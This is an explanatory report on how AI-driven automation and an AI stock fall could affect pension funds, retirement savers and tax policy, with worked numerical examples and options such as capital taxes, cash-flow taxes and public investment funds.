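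| Payroll growth per year | Contribution needed to clear the deficit (% of payroll) |
|---|---|
| +3% | 4.6% |
| 0% | 5.9% |
| −2% | 6.9% |

A fully funded plan doesn't develop a shortfall because fewer workers join, since someone who never joins never collects a pension. But if a plan already has a deficit, the deficit stays the same size while the payroll that pays for it shrinks.

A fund also has less cash when fewer members contribute. Suppose it pays $6 million a year in pensions, collects $5 million in contributions and earns $3.2 million in dividends and interest. It has $2.2 million left to invest. If contributions fall to $2 million, it has to sell $0.8 million of assets every year, including years when buyers are scarce.

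The sponsor, the employer that has to make up a deficit, might be richer or poorer after automation. A company that automated successfully would have fewer members and more profit to pay them with. A software company whose customers switched to AI could lose its income at the same time as its pension fund lost money on shares in similar companies. In the United States and Britain, public insurers pay most of the pension if a private employer fails.

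State and local governments have no such insurer and rely on taxes. When share prices fall, these governments collect less capital gains tax and owe their pension funds more. Job losses would cut their income tax revenue too. Randazzo also points out that AI could raise tax revenue if it made the economy grow faster, and that better medicine could raise pension costs by lengthening lives.

### How much pension funds depend on AI companies

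State and local pension funds held $578 billion to $707 billion of investments in AI-related companies, or 9 to 11 percent of their assets, according to an Equable analysis described in *There is no escaping* (John, 2026). Few funds chose this exposure. They have it because they own broad collections of shares, and AI companies have become a large part of the market. The Los Angeles County fund found that 8 to 19 percent of its holdings were in AI, depending on the definition.

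Shares of Nvidia, these funds' largest AI holding, fell 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, 2026, a period in which its chief executive resigned. They then recovered part of the loss. The 46 million Nvidia shares that California's public employee fund reported in June would have been worth about $11 billion at the peak and $5.8 billion at the low. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, estimates that Nvidia makes up about 2.5 percent of the average public fund, so the whole fall would have cost that fund about 1.2 percent of its assets.

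A fall in all AI shares together would hurt much more. International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) put the losses across the group at $6 trillion by the middle of November. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies building AI infrastructure make up about 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, according to 赵's *如何回避AI？*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. If the example fund's $50 million of shares followed that index, $20 million would be in those companies. Halving their price would lower the funded ratio from 80 to 70 percent, even if no other share price changed.

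Bonds offer less protection than they used to, because AI-related borrowers have issued nearly half of this year's highly rated corporate bonds. Palladino (2026), in *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble*, objects that workers' retirement accounts are paying for data centers most Americans oppose. This is more accurate for new bonds than for shares, because a fund that buys existing shares pays their previous owner and doesn't directly finance construction.

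Avoiding AI shares has been expensive. An index of AI-related shares beat the wider market by about 11 percentage points a year over roughly two years, and a manager at the Finnish pension insurer Elo told Bloomberg that limiting AI holdings could hurt returns if the outperformance continued. The analysis firm Markov Processes International found that about 50 large pension funds have, on average, no more exposure to AI than the market does. A fund that cut back would therefore have less exposure than the market, a bet most trustees are reluctant to make.

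According to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on "hidden" AI risks in pension portfolios*, Britain's Pensions Regulator has asked trustees to take the less drastic step of adding up their AI exposure across all types of assets and testing whether their other investments would still protect them in a severe fall. This is sensible, but a fund that knows its exposure will still lose money if AI shares collapse.

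Randazzo told *Fortune* that taxpayers and users of public services bear such losses first, because governments have to raise contributions. Public employees can lose later if their plan reduces future benefits or stops raising pensions in line with prices.

### Two savers who lose their wages

In a defined contribution plan, no sponsor covers a shortfall, and contributions stop when pay stops. Suppose two people, one aged 30 and the other 60, each earn $60,000 and have saved $6,000 a year since they were 25 in shares that return 4 percent a year after inflation. Automation ends both their jobs, and their shares double in price because companies now earn more. After that, the shares again return 4 percent a year.

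| | Saver aged 30 | Saver aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Account when wages stop | $32,500 | $442,000 |
| Account after shares double | $65,000 | $884,000 |
| Account each expected at 67 | $629,000 | $629,000 |
| Part of that which depended on future contributions | 78% | 8% |
| Account at 67 if neither works again or withdraws money | $277,000 | $1,163,000 |

The younger saver ends up with less than half of what she expected, because she had yet to do most of her retirement saving. Share prices would have to rise about 4.5 times to make up for the missing contributions.

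The older saver could stop working at 60, spend $40,000 a year from her account and still have $847,000 at 67. The younger one would run out of money in the second year at that rate of spending.

Many 60-year-olds would do worse, because savers usually move into bonds as retirement approaches. If half of the older saver's account had been in bonds that kept their value and also returned 4 percent, she would have $556,000 at 67 after the same withdrawals, about 12 percent less than planned.

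The younger saver would gain most from finding another job. If she finds one after five years at 20 percent less pay and again saves a tenth of it, she reaches 67 with about $578,000. With that job but no doubling in shares, she would have $440,000, compared with $277,000 if shares doubled and she found no job.

Finding work is harder for older people. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (Pizzinelli and Tavares, 2025) found that in American data from 2010 to 2019, a college-educated man in the youngest group needed just under three months on average to find a job, and one aged 55 to 69 needed about two months longer. It also found that a larger share of older workers than of younger ones are in occupations where AI is likely to help people rather than replace them, so fewer older workers may need to look for a new job.

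### Who owns the shares

Higher returns on capital would offset lower wages only for people who own enough capital. Suppose output stays the same and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. A worker earning $60,000 loses a quarter of her wage, or $15,000. Capital income rises from 40 to 55 percent of output, an increase of 37.5 percent. She breaks even only if she already had $40,000 in capital income, which requires $1 million of assets at a 4 percent yield.

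Few workers have anything like this. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, about 54 percent of American families had a retirement account, and the median balance among those families was about $87,000. The median was about $19,000 for families headed by someone under 35 and $185,000 for those headed by someone aged 55 to 64. At 4 percent, an $87,000 account yields about $3,500 a year, and a 37.5 percent increase would add $1,300, less than a tenth of the lost wage.

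Shares are even more unevenly spread. In the same survey, about a third of families in the lower half of the income distribution owned any, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, compared with about 95 percent of the top tenth. (The survey leaves out Social Security and traditional employer pensions, which for many families are worth more than their accounts.)

Since then, the wealth gap between old and young families has widened. In the latest edition of the survey, the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), the median wealth of families headed by someone 75 or older rose by 37 percent in three years, while that of the youngest families fell by 23 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). The median for all families rose by only 2 percent. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest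 age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) links the gains of the oldest families to rising share prices, the same pattern as with the two savers, but without any job losses.

Shares made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, above the 27 percent of early 2000, when the internet boom peaked, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). But figures for all households together are a misleading guide to how well protected Americans are, because they mostly describe the rich, who own most of the shares.

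Australia spreads share ownership more widely than the United States because its employers must contribute to their employees' pensions, which gives nearly every employee some shares. The required contribution has been 12 percent of wages since July 2025. American pension plans hold more assets relative to GDP, but participation is voluntary and many families have no account. Australian contributions are still proportional to wages, and they stop when a worker loses her job.

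### Buying shares as insurance against losing a wage

Some advise workers who fear automation to hold more shares, which should gain value if income moves from wages to profits. Chen's model of AI shares as insurance gives this advice a formal basis.

The main problem with this advice for young workers is that they own too few shares. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the 30-year-old saver's future wages are worth about $1.15 million. When her shares double, she gains $32,500, which covers less than 3 percent of the loss. The 60-year-old gains $442,000, which more than covers her remaining wages of $360,000, because she has already saved a lot and has little pay left to lose.

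Shares also tend to fall in recessions, when people lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. Suppose the older saver's shares fell by 30 percent in the recession in which she lost her job, and she again spent $40,000 a year until 67. She would have about $91,000 left if she had held only shares, and $178,000 if she had held half in bonds.

An older finding makes the advice look even worse for the young. Financial planners often tell young people to hold mostly shares because they assume future wages are steady, like the interest on a bond. In 2007 the economists Luca Benzoni, Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Robert Goldstein modeled what happens if wages and dividends drift apart for a few years but return to the same long-run path. A young worker's future wages then behave like shares, because a lasting fall in dividends eventually lowers her pay too. They concluded that young investors in their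 model should bet against the stock market. Older workers retire before the link has much effect, so their wages remain more like a bond.

How quickly wages follow dividends matters a great deal. If dividends fall permanently and wages close 15 percent of the remaining gap each year, the 30-year-old's wages would reflect, on average, about 85 percent of that fall over the next 37 years. The 60-year-old's would reflect about 45 percent over her last seven years of work.

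Wages and dividends can move together in the long run only if the labor share is fairly stable. Rapid automation would break this link, because dividends would rise while wages fell. The advice to buy shares as insurance against automation therefore holds only if automation lowers the labor share. If AI makes the economy grow and the labor share holds steady, wages and dividends rise together, and a worker who has bought extra shares has only added to the risk she already had from her job.

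A worker might try to insure against automation more cheaply by buying only AI stocks, but her protection would depend on events that have nothing to do with her wage. Nvidia lost nearly half its value in seven weeks without any sign that automation had become less likely. The companies that eventually replace workers may also not be publicly traded yet. An S&P 500 index fund already puts about 40% of its money into AI infrastructure companies, which gives many savers a good deal of this insurance by default. People who work for AI companies have the least reason to buy more, since they could lose their jobs and savings in the same crash.

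## Paying pensions from capital income

If automation moves income from wages to capital, governments could pay pensions out of capital income. In the example country, GDP rises from 100 to 125, the wage bill falls from 60 to 50 and capital income rises from 40 to 75. Pensions cost 12, but a 20 percent contribution on wages raises only 10.

The table shows what it would take for the government to raise the missing 2, or to raise all 12 from sources other than wages. It assumes that consumption is two thirds of GDP, that a third of capital income is profit above the cost of capital, and that nobody changes their behavior in response to the tax.

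| Source of money | Size of the source | To raise the missing 2 | To raise all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50 | 4% on top of the existing 20% | 24% |
| Consumption | 83 | 2.4% | 14% |
| All capital income | 75 | 2.7% | 16% |
| Profits above the cost of capital | 25 | 8% | 48% |
| A public investment fund | – | A fund worth 70% of GDP | A fund worth 417% of GDP |

(The fund earns 4.3 percent a year after inflation, as Norway's has, but spends only 2.3 percent of its value, so that it keeps pace with an economy growing by 2 percent.)

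Most of the tax rates needed to raise the missing 2 are low. The difficulties are who would pay, how they would respond, and whether voters would keep supporting pensions that workers no longer pay for.

### General revenue

The simplest option is to pay part of pensions from the government's general budget, as Spain already does. In the "capital takes all" scenario for the United States, the extra federal tax receipts were more than three times the Social Security gap.

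The main objection to paying pensions from capital income is that other public services need the money too. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* models the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. In that model, automation raises output by 12 percent, but the budget deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of value added if health care, education and other public services expand as much as people want. Governments could afford 7.3 percent more public services without a larger deficit, but people would want 11.3 percent more.

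If pensions and other cash benefits rose only with prices or wages, they would shrink relative to the economy, and the savings would more than cover the difference. In effect, pensioners would fund the hospitals through pensions that lagged behind economic growth. A government that used the extra revenue to keep pensions growing with GDP would need another way to fund hospitals.

General revenue also depends on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about three quarters of US federal revenue to labor, a little more than RAND's figure of two thirds.

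### Which tax suits which stage

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have worked out how the best mix of taxes would change as AI replaces workers. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, give each tax a role at each stage:

| | Tax on labor | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital income |
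|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| AI does most work, but people still consume most output | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Autonomous AI systems produce most output and use much of it themselves | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

Labor taxes lose their role because the most they can raise shrinks as labor's share of output falls. If people work 0.5 percent more when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent, Korinek and Lockwood's formula puts the maximum at 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent. At a labor share of 20 percent, the maximum is 18 percent of output, and collecting it would take a tax rate of about 90 percent.

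Consumption taxes come next because people pay them whatever the source of their money, and these taxes don't discourage saving. If a saver earns 7 percent and the government takes a fifth of that return, she keeps 5.6 percent. With a constant consumption tax, she pays the same rate whether she spends now or later, so she still gains 7 percent by waiting.

Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25 percent consumption tax takes a fifth of each (0.25 / 1.25). A retiree living on $500,000 of savings could buy a fifth less with it, while a pay-as-you-go pension that rises with prices would rise to cover the tax. A consumption tax that paid for public pensions would therefore partly transfer money from retirees with savings to retirees without them.

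If the example country compensates pensioners in this way, the rate needed to cover the missing 2 rises from 2.4 to 2.8 percent.

The usual objection to consumption taxes is that they fall most heavily on poor people, who spend nearly everything they earn. An owner who reinvests her profits pays nothing until she spends them, and a foreign owner may never pay at all. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus net saving, at rates that rise with the amount. They calculate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

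Many proposals for AI taxes fit into this framework. A tax on tokens, the units in which companies bill for AI-generated text, works as a consumption tax if only consumers pay it. If businesses paid it too, every product that uses AI would cost more to produce. A tax on robots or computing hardware discourages investment from the start, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for the last stage. Growiec and colleagues are doubtful about token taxes in the long run, because in their model the share of income going to AI software eventually shrinks toward zero.

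### Taxing capital and profits

Governments can also raise existing taxes on capital income, such as corporate and capital gains taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Zachary Liscow that current taxes reach about 60 percent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 percent of Americans, so higher rates could raise money without a new kind of tax.

ITIF objects that such taxes weaken firms' incentive to invest in technologies that raise productivity. The effect could be large. If savers insist on 7 percent after tax and machines lose 5 percent of their value each year, a 20 percent tax on the return means machines have to earn 8.75 percent before tax. By the formula for the return on capital, the country would then have about an eighth less capital relative to output. This is an upper estimate, since savers would probably accept a somewhat lower return.

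Capital can also leave the country. If one government raises its tax rate on capital and others don't, it collects less than it expects and loses more investment than it would in a closed economy. Price and Suresh recommend stopping companies from moving patents and software to foreign subsidiaries to avoid tax. Growiec and colleagues report a proposal to tax companies according to their sales in a country, which are harder to move than headquarters.

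Taxes on rents avoid most of the damage to investment. A rent is income above what it takes to get someone to invest, such as the income from land or a monopoly. Investors would invest without it, so in principle the government can tax it heavily. Land can't move abroad, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, according to figures cited by Growiec and colleagues. In the example country, raising the missing 2 from that income would take a tax of at least 32 percent.

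Monopoly profits may be a larger source. Chris Murphy estimated for Australia's Productivity Commission that 54 percent of the country's corporate tax base is economic rent, according to the Centre for Independent Studies' *The Unworkable Solution*, which opposes taxing companies on this basis.

Rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for taking risk. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth pays back $107 million. The investors have earned an ordinary 7 percent overall, but the successful company, viewed alone, appears to have earned a large rent. A 20 percent tax on everything it earned above a normal return would take about $19 million and leave the investors with a loss of 12 percent, unless the government also compensated them for the nine failures.

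### When a tax works like a shareholding

A business cash-flow tax deals with this by treating gains and losses alike. The company deducts the whole cost of a machine in the year it buys it, then pays tax on everything the machine brings in. *Cash-Flow Tax*, an online encyclopedia entry, traces the idea to the economist E. Cary Brown in 1948 and calls the government a "silent partner".

Suppose the rate is 20 percent and a company buys a machine for $100. The deduction saves it $20 in tax, so the government has in effect put in $20 and the owners $80. A year later they divide the proceeds in the same proportion:

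| The machine brings in | Government gets | Owners get | Return to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $107 | $21.40 | $85.60 | 7% |
| $150 | $30.00 | $120.00 | 50% |
| $60 | $12.00 | $48.00 | −40% |

If the government had instead paid $20 for a fifth of the shares in the project, it would have received the same amounts. The Adam Smith Institute's *Where Paul Ryan and Matt Bruenig agree* reports that Scott Greenberg of the Tax Foundation used this reasoning to call the policy writer Matt Bruenig's plan for a fund owned by all citizens equivalent to a tax on business cash flow.

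The institute sets aside how the government would pay for the shares, which matters a great deal. The company with $100 million of machines and a valuable patent earns $15 million a year after depreciation and is worth $214 million on the stock market. A public fund that buys a fifth of it pays about $43 million and receives $3 million a year, an ordinary 7 percent return. A 20 percent cash-flow tax raises the same $3 million a year, and the government pays nothing for it because the company made its investments before the tax existed.

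Buying shares through a fund and taxing profits are equivalent for new projects, but not for companies that are already valuable. A fund that buys shares after investors have recognized the profits from AI pays for those profits in the share price, while a tax can still collect part of them. Owners would rightly see such a tax as partial confiscation. Some proposals combine the two by making companies hand over new shares as a one-time tax.

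The equivalence also fails if the government doesn't pay its share of losses. A start-up with no other income can't use a deduction worth $20. If the government sends it $20 in cash, the start-up earns 7 percent on the $100 machine that returns $107. If the government only lets it subtract the $100 from next year's income, it earns 5.6 percent, as it would under an ordinary tax on investment. Higher rates on larger profits have a similar effect, according to *The right tax at the right time*, because the government would then take a larger share of gains than of losses.

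Unlike a tax, shares come with votes. Some politicians would want to use those votes for industrial policy or social goals, while others would worry about favoritism. Dynan and colleagues warn that rules keeping a fund passive could erode over time.

Public ownership of shares might last longer than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling the public's shares would meet more legal and political resistance. Avoidance would also be harder, because companies avoid tax to pay their shareholders more, and the government would be a shareholder.

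For countries without large AI companies, the biggest difference between a public fund and a tax on capital income is that the fund can own foreign shares. In the European model, if foreigners own all the additional capital, the deficit rises even when public services don't grow, because the income leaves the country before the government can tax much of it. A Spanish public fund could own part of the American companies that receive that income.

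### What public funds have earned

Norway built the best-known public fund out of oil revenue, so no generation had to pay for it out of wages. The fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner in mid-2026, with 72.1 percent in shares, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. It returned 9.4 percent in the first half of that year. From 1998 to 2025 it returned 6.6 percent a year, or 4.3 percent after inflation and costs, according to the manager's *Key figures*.

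The fund's managers warn that it could lose much of its value. A 30 percent fall in share prices would cost it about 4,900 billion kroner, nearly three times what it earned in those six months.

Canada's public pension plan is a closer model for countries with pay-as-you-go pensions because its money comes from contributions on wages. The fund held C$863.6 billion at the end of June 2026 and had returned a nominal 9.4 percent a year over the previous ten years, according to Wealth Professional's *CPP Investments posts strongest quarter in over a decade*. Since 1999 it has earned C$609.3 billion, about 70 percent of what it now holds. Canada's Chief Actuary considers the plan sustainable for the next 75 years, according to CPP Investments' *The Fund*.

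The Canadian fund picks many of its own investments, which can be costly. Investment Executive's *CPP Investments earned 7.8% for fiscal 2026, net assets total $793.3 billion* reports that the fund returned 7.8 percent in the year to March 2026, while its benchmark portfolio returned 13.2 percent. The difference is about C$39 billion on the C$714 billion the fund started with. The fund also received C$22 billion more from the pension plan that year than it paid out, so its finances still depend on wages. If automation cut the wage bill, the fund would have to start selling assets earlier than planned.

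Japan's public pension reserves were worth 42.7 percent of GDP at the end of 2024, about five times the equivalent share for the American trust fund. Dynan and colleagues describe the Japanese government's investments in recent decades as a leveraged bet on business capital, meaning that it borrowed to buy assets expected to earn more than the interest on the debt.

Borrowing to invest would be less attractive for the United States today. The government pays 3.31 percent after inflation on 30-year bonds. If a fund earned Norway's 4.3 percent, the annual profit would be about 1 percent of the amount borrowed. To cover a gap of 1.6 percent of GDP, as in the example country, the government would have to borrow and invest about 160 percent of GDP. A fund holding only shares might earn more, at greater risk.

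Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could start buying a modest amount of shares now, or pass a law under which purchases begin automatically once capital's share of income exceeds a set level. A serious weakness of the automatic version is that the fund would probably start buying after prices had risen, because share prices respond to expected profits, while income statistics show a rise in capital's share only after it has happened.

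Buying early is also hard, because much of the value may arise before companies go public. According to figures that Dynan and colleagues cite, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

### Shares for individuals

Governments could also give the shares to individuals, a policy known as universal basic capital. Suppose each 20-year-old in the example country receives $8,000 of shares that earn 4.3 percent a year after inflation. At 65, each has about $53,000, enough to provide $4,000 a year for 20 years, which equals each retiree's part of the missing money. But the first payments come 45 years after the first gifts, so the policy doesn't help people who are already old.

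Growiec and colleagues find that universal basic capital is the only policy in their survey that makes ownership of capital more equal, rather than just the income from it. They also warn that it works only if people can't sell their shares or buy up other people's. A 20-year-old without a job, for example, would have a strong reason to sell.

Dynan and colleagues describe two ways to set up such accounts. The government could keep the shares in a public fund and give each person a claim that she can't sell and must turn into a lifetime income in old age. This is safe and cheap, but it may not feel like ownership. Or the government could put an index fund in a private account and let her manage it, but then she bears the risk of a crash or of her own mistakes.

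### One generation pays twice

Automation could greatly widen the gap between returns on pay-as-you-go and funded pensions. If the wage bill shrank by 1 percent a year, a dollar contributed to a pay-as-you-go pension would pay back 74 cents after 30 years. A dollar invested in a funded pension at 4.3 percent a year would pay back $3.54.

The drawback is that someone still has to support the people who have already retired. Suppose pay in the example country has fallen to $33,333 and stays there. A 20-year-old pays 24 percent of her wage to cover current pensions of $24,000. To save for an equal pension of her own at a 4.3 percent return, she needs to put aside another 7 percent, or 31 percent in total. Once the last pensioner under the old system has died, workers pay only the 7 percent. Later generations gain a great deal, but workers during the transition pay for two sets of pensions out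 of wages that have just fallen by a sixth.

If the government borrows to pay the old pensions, it spreads the cost over more generations, but taxpayers then owe interest on the debt. The remaining gain is the return on shares minus the interest on government bonds, about one percentage point at the rates above, and it carries the risk of owning shares.

A tax on capital income could pay for the old pensions instead. It would start at 16 percent and fall as the old pensioners died. Workers would pay 7 percent from the beginning, and the cost of the old pensions would fall on the owners of capital, whose income has nearly doubled. The tax would also apply to workers' new accounts unless the government exempted them, lowering their return from 4.3 to about 3.6 percent.

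Canada avoided much of the problem by adding a funded layer to its existing pension. Contributions to the additional account began in 2019, and it held C$90.2 billion by June 2026, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *CPP fund hits $863.6 billion on strongest quarter in over a decade*. Workers pay only for their own extra pension. But someone who was 60 in 2019 will get very little from it, and the older part of the plan still depends on the wages of current workers.

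### Pensions when jobs are scarce

If workers no longer had to pay for pensions, employing them would be cheaper. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing American payroll taxes, which also finance part of Medicare, would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent. A company that could replace a worker who costs $100 with a machine that costs $90 would then keep the worker, who would cost only $85.

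Americans regard Social Security as something they have earned by paying into it, which gives it political protection that other benefits lack. Dynan and colleagues expect that funding it from general revenue would weaken this protection. The government would also have to keep recording people's earnings to calculate their pensions, even though nobody would still be paying contributions on those earnings.

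A survey of 12,000 Americans shows how attached people are to work. When asked how people should get an income if robots did almost all paid work, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult.

For decades governments have raised the pension age to save money, but if there were a lasting shortage of jobs, it might be better to let older people retire earlier. The United States created Social Security in the 1930s partly to free up jobs for younger workers.

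Earlier retirement could cost the government little if unemployed people fill the vacated jobs. Suppose ten workers in the example country, each earning $40,000, retire early on pensions of $24,000, and ten unemployed people, each receiving $20,000 in benefits, take their jobs. The government pays $240,000 more in pensions and saves $200,000 in benefits, for a net cost of $40,000 a year. If companies fill only five of the jobs, the government saves $100,000 in benefits and loses $40,000 in contributions from the unfilled jobs, and the net cost rises to $180,000.

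The result depends on whether the unemployed can do the jobs that older people leave. An unemployed call-center worker can't replace a retiring electrician, for example. In ordinary times the number of jobs also isn't fixed, so a country that lowered its pension age because of a temporary slump would end up with fewer workers and a larger pension bill.

Retirement may be easier to bear than unemployment. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job felt about the same as before.

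Younger people without work need different help, because they are losing their future pensions. Congress could give them pension credits for the years they are out of work, as if they had still been earning.

If the government only records such credits, it adds to the pension system's debts by promising larger pensions without new money. Paying the contributions as well provides money for current retirees at once. When 50 of the example country's 300 workers lose their $40,000 jobs, contributions of 20 percent on their former wages come to $400,000 a year, equal to the pension system's shortfall.
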